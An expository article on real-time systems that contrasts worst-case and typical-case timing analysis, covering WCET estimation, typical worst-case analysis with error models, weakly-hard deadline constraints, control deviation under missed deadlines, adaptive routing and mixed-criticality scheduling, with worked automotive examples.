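# Typical-case analysis in real-time systems and the risk of excluding rare pathological behaviour

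## Worst-case bounds, typical-case bounds and the gap between them

A real-time system, such as a pacemaker, an airbag controller or an aircraft's flight controls, must deliver correct results on time. Safety engineers traditionally analyse the worst case. They find an upper bound on execution time that no run of the software can exceed, then prove that every result arrives on time even if the software takes that long. Typical-case analysis adds a second, tighter bound by leaving out executions that are possible but rare. Engineers can then build a faster system or fit more functions onto the same processor. The danger is that one of the excluded executions occurs in service and nobody has worked out what happens next.

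### Deadlines and response times

Modern cars run feedback control software for the engine, brakes and suspension on many small computers, as Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. A brake program, for example, might start every 10 milliseconds, read the wheel-speed sensors, compute a brake pressure and send it to the actuators. Real-time engineers call such a repeatedly started program a *task*. Its *deadline* is the latest acceptable moment for the result, here 10 milliseconds after the start, when the next round begins. A deadline is *hard* if missing it once counts as a failure of the system, and *soft* if the system may sometimes miss it with some loss of quality, as a dashboard display may.

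The braking task seldom has the processor to itself, so its *response time*, from activation to completion, includes any time it spends waiting for other tasks. Say that a sensor task starts every 5 milliseconds, needs up to 1 millisecond, and always interrupts the braking task. If the braking task needs up to 6 milliseconds of processor time, its longest response time R satisfies

R = 6 + ⌈R/5⌉ × 1

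where the brackets mean rounding up, so that ⌈R/5⌉ counts how often the sensor task can start within R. Begin with R = 6. The sensor task starts twice in that time, which pushes R to 8. Within 8 milliseconds it still starts only twice, so R settles there, and the brake command goes out with 2 milliseconds to spare. The general form has one such term for every task of higher priority. Vestal (2007), who uses it in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, also points to its weak spot. The calculation guarantees deadlines only as far as its assumptions hold, and a particularly troublesome assumption is that no task ever runs longer than the execution time entered for it.

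### Why the worst case is hard to find

The 6 milliseconds are a *worst-case execution time* (WCET), an upper limit on how long any execution of a piece of software can take on given hardware. The longest time the software could really take is usually unknown. According to the survey *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (2008) by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, this true longest time is at or above the longest measured time, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs and hardware states. A sound WCET is at or above the true longest time.

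No method can find such a limit for every program, because it would also determine whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by bounding every loop and recursion. A static analyser, which examines the program without running it, can then follow the three steps described in *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026). It bounds how often each part of the program can repeat, works out how long each uninterrupted stretch of instructions can take on the target processor, and then searches for the path through the program with the largest total time.

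Modern hardware complicates this procedure. On early processors, an engineer could look up the time for each instruction in the manual and add up the times. Processors now keep recently used instructions and data in a *cache*, a small fast memory, and overlap the execution of several instructions. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the processor state left by earlier instructions. An analyser that cannot tell what is in the cache could assume that every access misses it. Even on a processor simple enough for that assumption to be safe, the resulting limit can be too loose to reflect any benefit from the cache.

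On other processors the assumption is unsafe. Many processors *speculate*, which means they guess which way a branch in the program will go and fetch instructions ahead of time. Wilhelm and colleagues describe how this affects the Motorola ColdFire 5307. When the next instruction is already in the cache, this processor has time to fetch further along the path it has guessed. If the guess is wrong, it must undo the work, and the unwanted instructions have already pushed useful ones out of the cache. A cache miss at the start would have delayed the processor long enough to prevent the bad guess, and the whole run would have been faster. An analyser therefore can't just add up the slowest outcome of each step. It has to follow every outcome it cannot rule out, and the number of cases may become very large.

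On a chip with several cores, programs running on one core can delay programs on another. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled the Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer whose four cores share a second-level cache, a bus and the main memory. Each core also has a private first-level cache, but other cores can still affect its contents. Everything in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core displaces an entry from the shared cache, the private copy can be lost too. In a car, a braking task's execution time may therefore depend on what the entertainment system is doing on another core.

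Manufacturers also leave much of this behaviour undocumented. Hölscher and colleagues chose two cheap microcontrollers because their timing is simple, but still had to reverse engineer the instruction caches. They warn that their tool cannot detect an error in the hardware model, and that any such error carries over into every bound computed with it. Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues (2025) write in *Worst-case performance for real-time systems* that the timing model for complex hardware usually rests on guesses from reverse engineering. Sound analysis of real, complex processors does exist. Hölscher and colleagues cite the industrial tool aiT, which is closed source and priced for the certification market. But even a proved WCET is only as good as the description of the chip behind it, so worst-case bounds, like typical-case ones, carry some uncertainty.

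### What a loose limit costs

Suppose that the braking task never takes more than 3 milliseconds. The scheduling calculation still reserves 6 milliseconds out of every 10, and no other task with a hard deadline may rely on the unused time. Such overly conservative limits waste processor capacity and raise the cost of the system, as the software-verification survey *ESBMC* (2026) observes. A low average running time does not reduce the time that must be reserved. Comparing hypothetical processors for real-time work, Schoeberl and colleagues prefer one with a lower proved limit to one that is faster on average, because the hard deadline depends on the limit.

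Schoeberl and colleagues call the difference between the proved limit and the true longest time *pessimism*, and note that its size is usually unknown because the true longest time is unknown. *Challenges and New Trends in Probabilistic Timing Analysis* (Quinton, Ernst and colleagues, 2012) gives two explanations for worst-case results that seem far too high compared with simulations. The analysis may have overestimated, so that no real execution takes that long, or the worst case may be real but so rare that no simulation hit it. An engineer cannot tell which from the simulations alone. Better analysis can remove overestimation without risk, but lowering the limit below a rare, real execution time can cause a failure in service.

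Engineers already work with several execution-time bounds for the same task. Vestal conjectures that a bound grows with the confidence required in it, and ties the choice of bound to the consequences of failure. Under the avionics standard DO-178B, a level A fault might cause the loss of the aircraft, while a level D fault might at worst be inconvenient. Vestal suggests that for a task of low criticality, engineers might use the longest time seen in tests of normal operation. For more critical tasks they might use tests built to provoke long runs, and for the most critical they might analyse program flow and count instruction cycles.

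### Four meanings of "typical"

A *typical-case bound* is a limit on duration, or on the quality of a result, that holds in every execution except those someone has classed as *pathological*. *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and Burns, 2020) describes pathological behaviours as extremely unlikely to occur in practice. Engineers derive typical-case bounds in at least four ways, and what they know about the executions outside the bound depends on the method.

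Typical worst-case analysis, which Quinton, Hanke and Ernst introduced in *Formal Analysis of Sporadic Overload in Real-Time Systems* (2012), uses two models of the same system. A safe model covers everything that can happen. A typical model omits the unlikely parts, for instance by treating an almost periodic task as exactly periodic. A formal description of the difference between the models yields a guarantee that the response time exceeds a value R at most m times in any k consecutive executions. Quinton, Ernst and colleagues stress that this guarantee is firm and involves no probability. The safe model also limits how late each exception can be. If the models come from recordings of the running system, the guarantee requires that the recordings contain the worst local behaviour for every length of window.

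Agrawal and colleagues suggest running a component many times under varied typical conditions and taking the worst measurement as the bound. The engineer then knows only that no worse result occurred in testing, not how bad an unseen execution could be. If service conditions match test conditions exactly, the chance that the next run is worse than all of a million test runs is about one in a million. This is weaker assurance than it may sound, because the braking task completes a million runs in under three hours. If service conditions differ, even the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

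Zini, Marković and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Butterflies*, use *nominal execution time* for a limit that is based on measurement and that the software may exceed in service. It is often the observed maximum plus a safety margin. In a soft real-time system it may be lower than the observed maximum, for example at the 95th percentile, so that one measured run in twenty took longer. Some runs are therefore expected to exceed the limit. Such a run, or the amount by which it exceeds the limit, is called an *exceedance*. Neither a margin nor a percentile limits the size of an exceedance, and Zini and colleagues warn that even a very small one can sometimes delay a task disproportionately, including a task other than the one that overran. Some systems enforce the limit by stopping a task that has used up its allowance. This protects the other tasks' time, but the interrupted task may have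 no result to deliver.

According to *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025), researchers moved towards probabilistic methods because static analysis tends to be too pessimistic and measurement too incomplete. A *probabilistic WCET* is a curve that gives, for each duration, an upper limit on the probability of exceeding it. An engineer picks an acceptable probability and reads off the duration. Maxim, Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2017) use one in a hundred million as an example of a threshold for a lower level of assurance, beyond which the scheduler can ignore any further demand. For a task that runs a hundred times a second, that threshold still allows an exceedance about every 278 hours on average.

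An exceedance probability does not show how exceedances cluster. Ten late brake commands in a thousand may be spread out or consecutive, and the car would respond very differently in each case. Davis, Burns and Griffin (2017) explain in *On the Meaning of pWCET Distributions and their use in Schedulability Analysis* that a probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET) curve can express either real randomness in the system and its surroundings or the analyst's lack of knowledge about them. The difference affects which further calculations are valid.

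### Duration and value

Most of this vocabulary was developed to describe time, where a high number is bad and the engineer needs an upper limit. Agrawal and colleagues also apply it to *value*, a number for how much a computation contributes to its required result. A low value is bad, so the engineer needs a lower limit, and an execution can be pathological because it contributes too little as well as because it runs too long. A worst-case duration is at least as large as the typical one, while a worst-case value is at most as large as the typical one.

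Suppose that the car also brakes for obstacles, using a neural network that looks for them in camera images. The network is a *learned component* ("learning-enabled component" in the technical literature), meaning software whose behaviour comes from machine learning. Its running time may be quite regular. Agrawal and colleagues note that many such networks take a predictable time because they perform a known number of layers of matrix arithmetic. It is much harder to predict how good the answer will be on a given image. Designers of safety-critical systems had long experience with uncertain timing and energy use, but much less with components whose usefulness was uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues call for methods that prove a lower limit on the value of a learned component, and concede that this is a lot to ask.

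Value and time also trade off against each other. Xu and colleagues point out that deeper networks are generally more accurate but need more computation, so a designer may accept longer running times to gain value. Value is also harder to monitor than time. A clock reveals an overrun, but a camera system that has missed a pedestrian may have no sign of the miss. The scheduling model of Agrawal and colleagues assumes that the system can determine, after each stage of a computation, how much value it has obtained, which is a demanding assumption for some learned components.

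### Three grounds for an exclusion

An *exclusion* is the decision to leave pathological executions out of an analysis, together with the reason for it. The reason matters more than the method used to obtain the bound. A bound taken from a week of testing may be harmless in one design, but another design's entire safety case may depend on it.

An error in a typical-case bound is harmless when safety does not depend on the bound. Agrawal and colleagues hold that the system must be safe in all circumstances and that the typical-case bound should serve only to make it faster under normal conditions. If the bound fails, the computation takes longer but still reaches its required value, because the designer has kept enough guaranteed value in reserve. This approach requires a sound worst-case bound on everything that safety does depend on, which is hard to get for a learned component.

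An engineer may instead accept that the excluded executions affect safety, and show that they are rare enough for the system to tolerate. The requirement then becomes a *weakly-hard constraint*, which limits deadline misses in any window of consecutive executions, for instance to one in any ten. A brake controller that misses a deadline can apply its previous command again, and at a steady speed the driver might notice nothing. The same miss could matter much more during an emergency stop, a point that Xu and colleagues make about control systems in general. So the engineer has to show both that misses are few and that the car stays safe under the worst pattern of misses the constraint allows.

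The remaining ground for excluding an execution is a judgement that it is too unlikely to matter. Vestal observes that the longest paths through a program, such as those that handle errors, may be so infrequent that they "should be ignored for low-to-moderate criticality tasks". The argument depends on the restriction to those tasks, because how often a failure can be tolerated depends on its consequences. The judgement can go wrong even for error-handling code, which hardly ever runs over the life of a car but does run when a sensor has failed or a message has gone missing, when a late brake command would be especially dangerous. An engineer who excludes the path has to estimate how often it runs in those conditions as well as overall.

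## Proofs that limit how often the typical bound fails

Typical worst-case analysis proves a limit on how many response times can exceed the typical-case bound in a given number of consecutive executions. It suits systems in which a task occasionally starts more often than usual, for example when an outside event triggers it in addition to its regular schedule.

### Analysing the system with and without the extra starts

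In their 2012 paper, Quinton and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks that share a processor and both start once every period P. The high-priority task needs P/3 of processor time and the low-priority task needs P/2, so if P is 12 milliseconds, they need 4 and 6 milliseconds. The high-priority task occasionally starts an extra time, in at most one period out of three.

The engineer analyses the system with the extra starts included. In the worst case, the high-priority task runs twice in a row and occupies the processor for the first 8 milliseconds. The low-priority task then runs for 4 milliseconds, until the next period begins and the high-priority task interrupts it for another 4. It finishes 18 milliseconds after its activation, which is 3P/2. The engineer then repeats the analysis without the extra starts. The high-priority task runs once and the low-priority task follows,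 which gives a typical-case bound of 10 milliseconds, or 5P/6. A single extra start adds 4 milliseconds of work but delays the low-priority task's completion by 8, because it pushes that task into the next period.

The delay also affects the next execution. The low-priority task starts again at 12 milliseconds, waits until 18 for its previous execution to finish, and completes at 24. This response takes 12 milliseconds, also above the typical bound of 10. The processor has then caught up, and later responses are normal. One extra start has caused two exceedances. If the deadline is the end of the period, only the 18-millisecond response misses it. The number of exceedances is an upper limit on the number of missed deadlines, as long as the typical bound is no longer than the deadline.

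### From extra starts to an error model

To count exceedances over a longer time, the engineer needs a description of what the second analysis left out. This *overload model* gives, for each number of extra starts, the shortest time in which that many can occur. From it the engineer calculates the *error model*, the largest number of exceedances in any k consecutive executions. When the extra starts come from one higher-priority task, the formula is

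err(k) = K × N(D(k + K) + R)

K is the largest number of executions of the analysed task that can fall into one *busy window*, a period when the processor always has unfinished work from that task or more urgent ones. An extra start cannot delay anything beyond its own busy window, so it causes at most K exceedances. In the example, K is 2. D(k + K) is the longest time that k + K consecutive starts of the task can span, and R is the task's worst-case response time. N gives the largest number of extra starts that fit into the resulting time. This time is longer than the k executions because an extra start shortly before them can leave a backlog, and one that arrives during the last execution can still delay it.

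Suppose the extra starts in the example are always at least three periods, or 36 milliseconds, apart. For 12 consecutive executions, the interval to consider is 13 × 12 + 18 = 174 milliseconds. At most five extra starts fit in this interval, so the formula gives a limit of 10 exceedances out of 12. The true maximum is 8, because each extra start delays two responses out of every three. The limit is correct but somewhat too high. It is of little use when extra starts are this frequent, and the method is more useful in systems where they are rare.

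If several tasks have extra starts, the engineer adds up their contributions. The calculation does not require the extra starts to be random or independent, which statistical methods for estimating exceedance probabilities often assume. Quinton and colleagues consider independence unrealistic for execution times too, because the data one execution leaves in the cache changes how long the next one takes.

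### The running-gear study

Quinton and colleagues applied the method to a recording from a vehicle's running gear, which includes the wheels and suspension. Twelve tasks shared one processor. Task 7 started almost exactly every 2.5 milliseconds, but outside events sometimes triggered extra starts, which made up about 0.4% of the total for that task. The researchers calculated how long Task 5, which had a very low priority and started every 10 milliseconds, could take to respond.

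They did so with two descriptions of execution time. The simpler one uses only the longest single execution of each task. The finer one gives the longest total for two executions in a row, for three, and so on. The finer description helps because task 7 mostly alternated between long and short executions. For example, if a long execution takes 1 millisecond and a short one takes 0.2, two in a row take 1.2 milliseconds, but the simpler description gives 2 milliseconds.

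| Description of execution time | With the extra starts | Without the extra starts |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single execution | Not schedulable | 4.473 ms |
| Longest total over consecutive executions | 8.616 ms | 4.288 ms |

With the simpler description, the proof failed when it included every activation, but leaving out 0.4% of one task's activations gave a bound of 4.473 milliseconds. The finer description brought the worst case down to 8.616 milliseconds without leaving anything out, so task 5 always finishes before its next start. An engineer therefore has reason to exclude executions only if the result must arrive sooner, say within 5 milliseconds.

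In that case the error model limits the number of late results to 7 in any 163 consecutive executions. Task 5 always finishes before it starts again, so K in the formula is 1. The 164 relevant starts span 163 × 10 = 1,630 milliseconds, and adding the worst-case response time gives 1,638.6. Under the overload model, seven extra starts of task 7 can occur within 1,392 milliseconds, but eight need at least 1,642, so at most seven fit. Each causes at most one late result. With one more execution, the time would grow to 1,648.6 milliseconds and the limit would rise to eight.

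Seven out of 163 is about 4%, ten times the share of activations that the researchers removed. Part of the difference arises because task 7 starts four times for every start of task 5, so an extra start in 0.4% of task 7's activations can affect about 1.6% of task 5's responses. The rest comes from clustering, because the overload model has to allow for seven extra starts in 1,630 milliseconds, when the average would be two or three. An engineer told that an analysis ignores 0.4% of events could easily underestimate how many results it affects.

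The slowest recorded response of task 5 took 4.142 milliseconds, which is below the typical bound of 4.288. The seven exceedances could occur only if extra starts arrived close together and at the worst moments.

### What the guarantee assumes

Quinton and colleagues call the result a safe bound, and their proof covers every sequence of starts that fits the overload model, but they derived that model from the recording. If a loose connector makes a sensor send its signal repeatedly, and task 7 starts eight extra times within 1,500 milliseconds, the limit of seven no longer applies. If two extra starts came 5 milliseconds apart, when the model requires at least 9, the worst-case response time of 8.616 milliseconds might also be wrong, because it depends on the minimum gap between starts. A recording from a vehicle with sound connectors would not reveal that either case could happen.

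An engineer can support the overload model with knowledge of the design, or enforce it by adding a filter that holds back any extra start that comes too early. The filter would protect task 5, but it would also delay the response to the event that caused the extra start, and the engineer would have to show that this delay is acceptable.

*Typical Worst Case Response-Time Analysis and its Use in Automotive Network Design* (2014) applies the method to a real CAN bus, the network over which a car's controllers exchange messages. It shows how to derive the required parameters from recorded traffic and from specifications, and how to verify them. A specification limits how often a controller may send each message. If recorded messages come closer together than the specification permits, the model is wrong and the engineer has to correct it. If the recording and the specification agree, the engineer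 still has to consider whether a faulty controller would keep to the specification.

The study also compares typical worst-case analysis with a rule of thumb common among car makers, which limits regularly repeated messages to a set share of the bus's capacity, such as 50%, and leaves the rest for irregular traffic. The rule is easy to check, but engineers can't use it to work out how late a particular message could be or how often it could be late. The study found typical worst-case analysis more accurate and more informative.

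### Better limits for bursts

Some messages on a CAN bus have two periods. A controller might normally report a value every 5 milliseconds but switch to every 2.5 while a function is active. *Formal Analysis of Sporadic Bursts in Real-Time Systems* (Quinton, Negrean and Ernst, 2013) works through an example with such a message. It has the highest priority and occupies the bus for 1.5 milliseconds. A second message takes 2 milliseconds, and a third, with the lowest priority, takes 3. No message can interrupt another's transmission.

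In the worst case for the 2-millisecond message, the lowest-priority message has just started and blocks the bus for 3 milliseconds. At the faster rate, four copies of the urgent message then go first and occupy the bus until 9 milliseconds, so the 2-millisecond message arrives after 11 milliseconds. At the normal rate, only one copy goes first, and the message arrives after 6.5 milliseconds.

The 2012 method handles such bursts poorly because it treats every start in a burst as a separate event that can delay a whole busy window of responses. The 2013 method counts the burst as one event. Its limit is the number of executions already waiting when the burst begins, plus those that start during the burst or in the busy window that follows. For example, if a burst of five extra starts lasts 10 milliseconds, the longest busy window is 12 milliseconds, and a low-priority message is sent every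 15 milliseconds, the 2012 method allows five exceedances. The 2013 method allows three, because one copy of the message can already be waiting and at most two can start during the 22 milliseconds of the burst and busy window.

The researchers tested the improved method on 1,000 randomly generated systems of six tasks. For 655 of them, the typical bound was less than half the worst-case response time, and at most 100 of 1,000 consecutive responses could exceed it. The researchers chose conditions that suited the method, with a normal load of 50% and bursts that pushed it above 100%, so the result does not show how many real systems would benefit. The limit also does not rule out 100 late responses in a row. To check for that, the engineer has to look at the error model for shorter windows.

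Later work applies the same reasoning to other sources of overload. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) considers jobs that repeat a computation after the system detects an error, and gives what it describes as a pessimistic upper limit on deadline misses. In *Deadline Miss Models for Temporarily Overloaded Systems*, Hammadeh (2019) extended the analysis to other scheduling rules, including one that always runs the task with the nearest deadline, and to chains in which one task's output starts the next. In one of two industrial case studies with the research arm of the electronics company Thales, the designers of satellite software wanted to add recovery tasks that they had not yet fully specified. Hammadeh calculated how much processor time these tasks could use without causing more deadline misses than the rest of the software tolerates.

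### Weakly-hard constraints

An error model bounds the number of late results. The engineer then has to compare this bound with a weakly-hard constraint, which specifies how many late results the system can tolerate. Such a constraint applies to overlapping windows of executions, so a task that may miss one deadline in any ten consecutive executions cannot miss both the tenth and the eleventh.

Designers can combine several constraints. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) gives the example of a task that may miss at most two deadlines in ten but never two in a row. The notation varies, so readers have to check what the numbers count. In *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024), the pair (1, 3) permits one miss in three executions. Xu and colleagues use the same pair to mean that at least one execution in three must meet its deadline, which permits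 two misses.

The effect of a miss also depends on what the system does with the late computation. It may stop the computation at the deadline (*Kill*) or let it finish and skip the next start (*Skip-Next*). Until a new command arrives, the actuator either repeats the last one (*Hold*) or receives a command of zero (*Zero*). *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) therefore includes the handling policy in the constraint and counts the periods in which a computation finishes and delivers a new command, whether or not that computation met its deadline.

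This matters when an engineer combines a proof about timing with one about control. Quinton and colleagues present typical worst-case analysis as a way to count deadline misses in systems where late tasks run to completion. But in the four control systems that Xu and colleagues compared, the Kill policies always gave the smallest deviations from the intended behaviour. An engineer who prefers Kill for better control must confirm that the limit on misses still holds under that policy.

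### How missed deadlines move a vehicle off course

A simplified steering controller shows why the pattern of misses matters. Suppose a car is 10 centimetres from the centre of its lane, and each command delivered on time halves the remaining distance. If the controller misses a deadline, the distance stays the same. The table gives, in centimetres, the distance from the centre after each of four periods and the largest difference from the path without misses.

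| Deadlines missed | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0 |
| First and second | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| First and third | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Third and fourth | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

In every row with misses, the controller misses half of its deadlines. But consecutive misses at the start, while the car still has a large error to correct, lead to a maximum deviation four times as large as misses at the end.

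Xu and colleagues make the same comparison for more realistic systems. They describe the state of the vehicle, such as its sideways position and heading, by a list of numbers x, and calculate it one period at a time:

x[k+1] = Φx[k] + Γu[k]

The matrix Φ describes how the vehicle moves by itself, and Γ describes the effect of the command u. If the controller meets its deadline, u is the newly computed command; otherwise, u is the previous command or zero, depending on the policy. Each pattern of met and missed deadlines produces one path. Xu and colleagues call the system safe if every permitted path stays within a chosen distance of the path without misses.

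The number of patterns doubles with every period, so 100 periods give 2^100 patterns, far too many to check. One of their methods follows every permitted pattern exactly for a short stretch, such as 16 periods. It then groups the states that the vehicle could have reached by the number of deadlines just missed, encloses each group in a slightly larger region, and continues from those regions. The result may overestimate the deviation but cannot underestimate it if the equation describes the vehicle correctly.

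Xu and colleagues tried this on a model of F1Tenth, an autonomous racing car, with a controller that runs every 20 milliseconds. They counted the car as safe if its deviation never exceeded 0.01. If the controller never misses two deadlines in a row, the deviation is guaranteed to stay below 0.0070, so the car is safe. If it may miss two in a row, the guaranteed bound rises to 0.0169, which is too high to prove safety. The car might still be safe, since the method can overestimate the deviation. In both cases the controller is stable, meaning it eventually brings the car back to its course, but a stability proof alone does not show whether the car might first swerve too far.

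The result also does not cover a sharp bend, because the model's equation approximates the car's motion near a straight line. Xu and colleagues point out that the acceptable deviation depends on the surroundings, since a swerve that is harmless on an empty road may cause a collision next to an obstacle.

Their results for an electrical circuit of resistors and capacitors show that the miss rate alone is a poor guide to the deviation. Three of the constraints they considered require the controller to meet at least half of its deadlines. The estimated deviation was 0.036 for at least one deadline met in any two, 0.0656 for two in any four, and 0.0899 for three in any six, which is above the acceptable limit of 0.07. The wider windows permit longer runs of misses. A much stricter constraint, at least five deadlines met in any six, gave the same deviation as one in any two, because both allow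 no more than one miss in a row. These figures come from sampled patterns rather than a full proof.

A low overall limit on exceedances is therefore not enough for a controller like the racing car's. In the running-gear study, at most 7 of 163 responses could exceed the typical bound, but the error model allows all three of three consecutive responses to exceed it. If the deadline were equal to the typical bound, the analysis could not rule out three misses in a row, and the car's controller is proven safe for only one.

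## Proofs about tasks that outrun their typical duration

An error model limits how often executions exceed the typical bound, but the engineer still has to know what happens when one does. A system that detects the delay early enough may be able to switch to a slower but more predictable plan or take processor time from other tasks. Many systems continue unchanged, so the engineer needs to work out in advance how far the delay can spread.

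### Choosing a route one road at a time

*Rapid Routing with Guaranteed Delay Bounds* (Baruah, 2019) studies networks in which each link has a guaranteed upper limit on its delay and an estimate of its typical delay. The aim is to arrive quickly under typical conditions and by the deadline under all conditions. Agrawal and Baruah, in *Adaptive Real-Time Routing in Polynomial Time*, illustrate the problem with a small network, which the following example reduces to three places. A vehicle has 25 minutes to get from a depot to a hospital. It can drive there directly or go through a junction, from which three roads lead to the hospital.

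| Road | Typical delay (min) | Longest delay (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to hospital, direct | 12 | 25 |
| Depot to junction | 4 | 10 |
| Junction to hospital, main road | 10 | 10 |
| Junction to hospital, back road | 6 | 20 |
| Junction to hospital, tunnel | 2 | 24 |

A driver who has to fix the whole route in advance chooses the direct road, which typically takes 12 minutes. The only other route certain to meet the deadline, through the junction and along the main road, typically takes 14.

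The vehicle can do better by deciding at the junction. Before it enters any road, it checks that

time used so far + longest delay on that road + longest delay on the safest route from its far end ≤ 25

At the depot, the sum for the road to the junction is 0 + 10 + 10 = 20, so the vehicle may take it. If the vehicle reaches the junction after the typical 4 minutes, it may take the back road, because 4 + 20 = 24. The tunnel is too risky, because its sum would be 28. By the back road, the vehicle typically arrives after 10 minutes, 2 minutes sooner than by the direct road. If the first road takes more than 5 minutes, the vehicle must use the main road, and it still arrives within 20 minutes.

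A wrong typical estimate cannot make the vehicle miss its deadline. If the back road usually takes 15 minutes instead of 6, the vehicle usually arrives after 19 minutes, which is on time but later than if it had taken the direct road. An error in the longest delay is more serious because the vehicle may arrive late. If the back road floods and takes 30 minutes, the vehicle is already on it. Agrawal and Baruah do not promise a timely arrival when a delay exceeds its guaranteed limit.

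They also consider a vehicle that knows whether a road took longer than its typical delay, but not by how much. Such a vehicle would take the main road after 4.5 minutes, although the back road is still safe, but planning takes little more effort than an ordinary shortest-route search. Baruah's original method uses the exact time and prepares a table for each junction, listing the best road for every amount of remaining time. The same road can be best for several separate ranges of remaining time, so a table can need more than one row per road, which Agrawal and Baruah had not expected. They constructed a network of 112 places in which a single table needs ten billion rows. Their own method avoids the tables by recalculating at each junction.

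The same check works for a computation that runs in stages, and Agrawal, Baruah and Burns later applied it to value. The check requires points at which the system can still change its plan, and an alternative with a known upper limit on its running time. A braking task that is halfway through its calculation may have no quicker alternative, in which case it has to finish and the extra time has to come from somewhere else.

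### Taking time from less critical tasks

In Vestal's 2007 model, the engineer checks whether a task meets its deadline by using the execution-time estimates for that task's criticality level, both for the task itself and for everything that can delay it. In one of Vestal's examples, a level B task starts every 2 milliseconds and needs 1 millisecond according to the level B estimate, or 2 according to the more cautious level A estimate. A level A task starts every 4 milliseconds and needs 1. Engineers usually give priority to the task with the shorter deadline, but then the level A task has no guaranteed time, because by the level A estimate the other task may use the whole processor. If the priorities are swapped, the level A task finishes within 1 millisecond and the level B task within 2, so both meet their deadlines.

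Vestal tried the approach on workloads from three avionics systems and measured how far all execution times could grow before the analysis could no longer guarantee every deadline. The approach raised this margin from 8% to 20% in the first system, from 24% to 76% in the second and from 7% to 70% in the third. Vestal calls these results suggestive but not conclusive, because the developers had not collected their data for this purpose. He had to use the longest measured time as the lower estimate and the time limit the operating system enforced as the higher one.

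The task data published for one of the systems do not clearly support the conjecture that margins grow with criticality. The enforced limits were 15% to 19% above the longest measured time for level A tasks and 0% to 48% above it for level D tasks. This may be because engineers test critical tasks more thoroughly, so the longest measured time is closer to the true maximum.

Changing priorities is not always enough. Suppose the braking task, which has a proved limit of 6 milliseconds, has never taken more than 3 in tests. It shares the processor with a suspension task that runs every 4 milliseconds, takes 1.5 and can interrupt it. If the braking task takes 3 milliseconds of processor time, it finishes within 6. If it takes 6, it may finish only after 10.5 and miss its 10-millisecond deadline. Giving the braking task priority would make the suspension task late instead, since it could wait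 3 milliseconds and finish after 4.5, when its next run is already due.

Baruah and Burns extended Vestal's model with a rule for this situation, which Graydon and Bate describe in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*. The scheduler suspends less critical tasks when a more critical one exceeds its lower estimate. In the example, this *mode switch* works as follows:

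1. In normal mode, both tasks run, and the operating system keeps track of how much processor time the braking task has used.
2. The braking task uses up its 3 milliseconds at the latest 6 milliseconds after its start. If it has finished by then, nothing changes.
3. If it has not finished, the operating system switches to high-criticality mode and holds back the suspension task, including the run due to start at 8 milliseconds.
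4. The braking task continues without interruption. It needs at most 3 more milliseconds and finishes by 9.
5. When the processor has no work left, the operating system returns to normal mode and the suspension task resumes.

The guarantee for the brake command still depends on the proved limit. If the braking task needed 8 milliseconds, its command would come after 11 milliseconds, even with no delay from the suspension task.

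### Whether the suspended work matters

Graydon and Bate object that researchers use "criticality" for several different things: how important a task is, how much confidence its time limit deserves, and its *safety integrity level* (SIL). Engineers derive a SIL from the severity and likelihood of the harm a function is meant to prevent, and use it to decide how rigorously to develop the software. A SIL is a poor guide to which task can wait, because a function with a high SIL may cause harm if its result is wrong but not if it is late. Another function may have a low SIL because its failure would hardly affect safety, even though that failure could be disastrous for the business.

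An engineer might class a car's suspension task as a comfort function, but the suspension also helps keep the tyres on the road, and brakes only work if the tyres grip. If an emergency stop on a rough surface gives the braking task so much to calculate that it overruns, the mode switch turns off the suspension control when the driver needs it most.

Graydon and Bate also question the assumption that a more trustworthy time limit is always larger. The assumption almost certainly holds when engineers compare the longest time seen in tests with the result of a sound static analysis. It may fail when they compare two static analysers, because the one that gives the lower limit may also be the better tested. This would do little harm, since the engineer could use the lower, more trustworthy limit in both modes. However, the mode switch would then bring no benefit.

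One reply is to reduce the less critical work instead of stopping it, which *Uniprocessor Mixed Criticality Scheduling* (Guo et al., 2018) calls *graceful degradation*. In the example, a shortened suspension calculation of up to 1 millisecond could still run at 8 milliseconds, and the brake command would be ready at exactly 10. Ekberg and Yi, whose model Graydon and Bate also discuss, let the designer choose which tasks run in each mode and how often, so the choice can be based on an analysis of what the car needs in an emergency. However, their model cannot return to an earlier mode, so a single overrun could leave the car with reduced functions until it restarts.

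Graydon and Bate suggest a more modest purpose for mixed-criticality scheduling. Safety standards generally require all software on a shared processor to meet the highest SIL of any function on it, unless the developers show that less critical software cannot interfere with more critical software. The scheduling proof can support that claim with respect to timing. The engineer must separately determine, from knowledge of the vehicle, whether the car can do without suspension control for a few milliseconds.

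In *38th European Conference on Real-Time Systems (ECRTS 2026)*, published by Schloss Dagstuhl, Khodabandeloo, Huang and Ekberg propose speeding up the processor towards the end of a long execution. If the processor in the example ran 25% faster for the last 2.5 milliseconds of braking work, that work would take 2 milliseconds, and the brake command would be ready after 10 milliseconds instead of 10.5. The suspension task would keep running. The method still needs a worst-case limit because it uses the largest amount of work that could remain to determine when to speed up.

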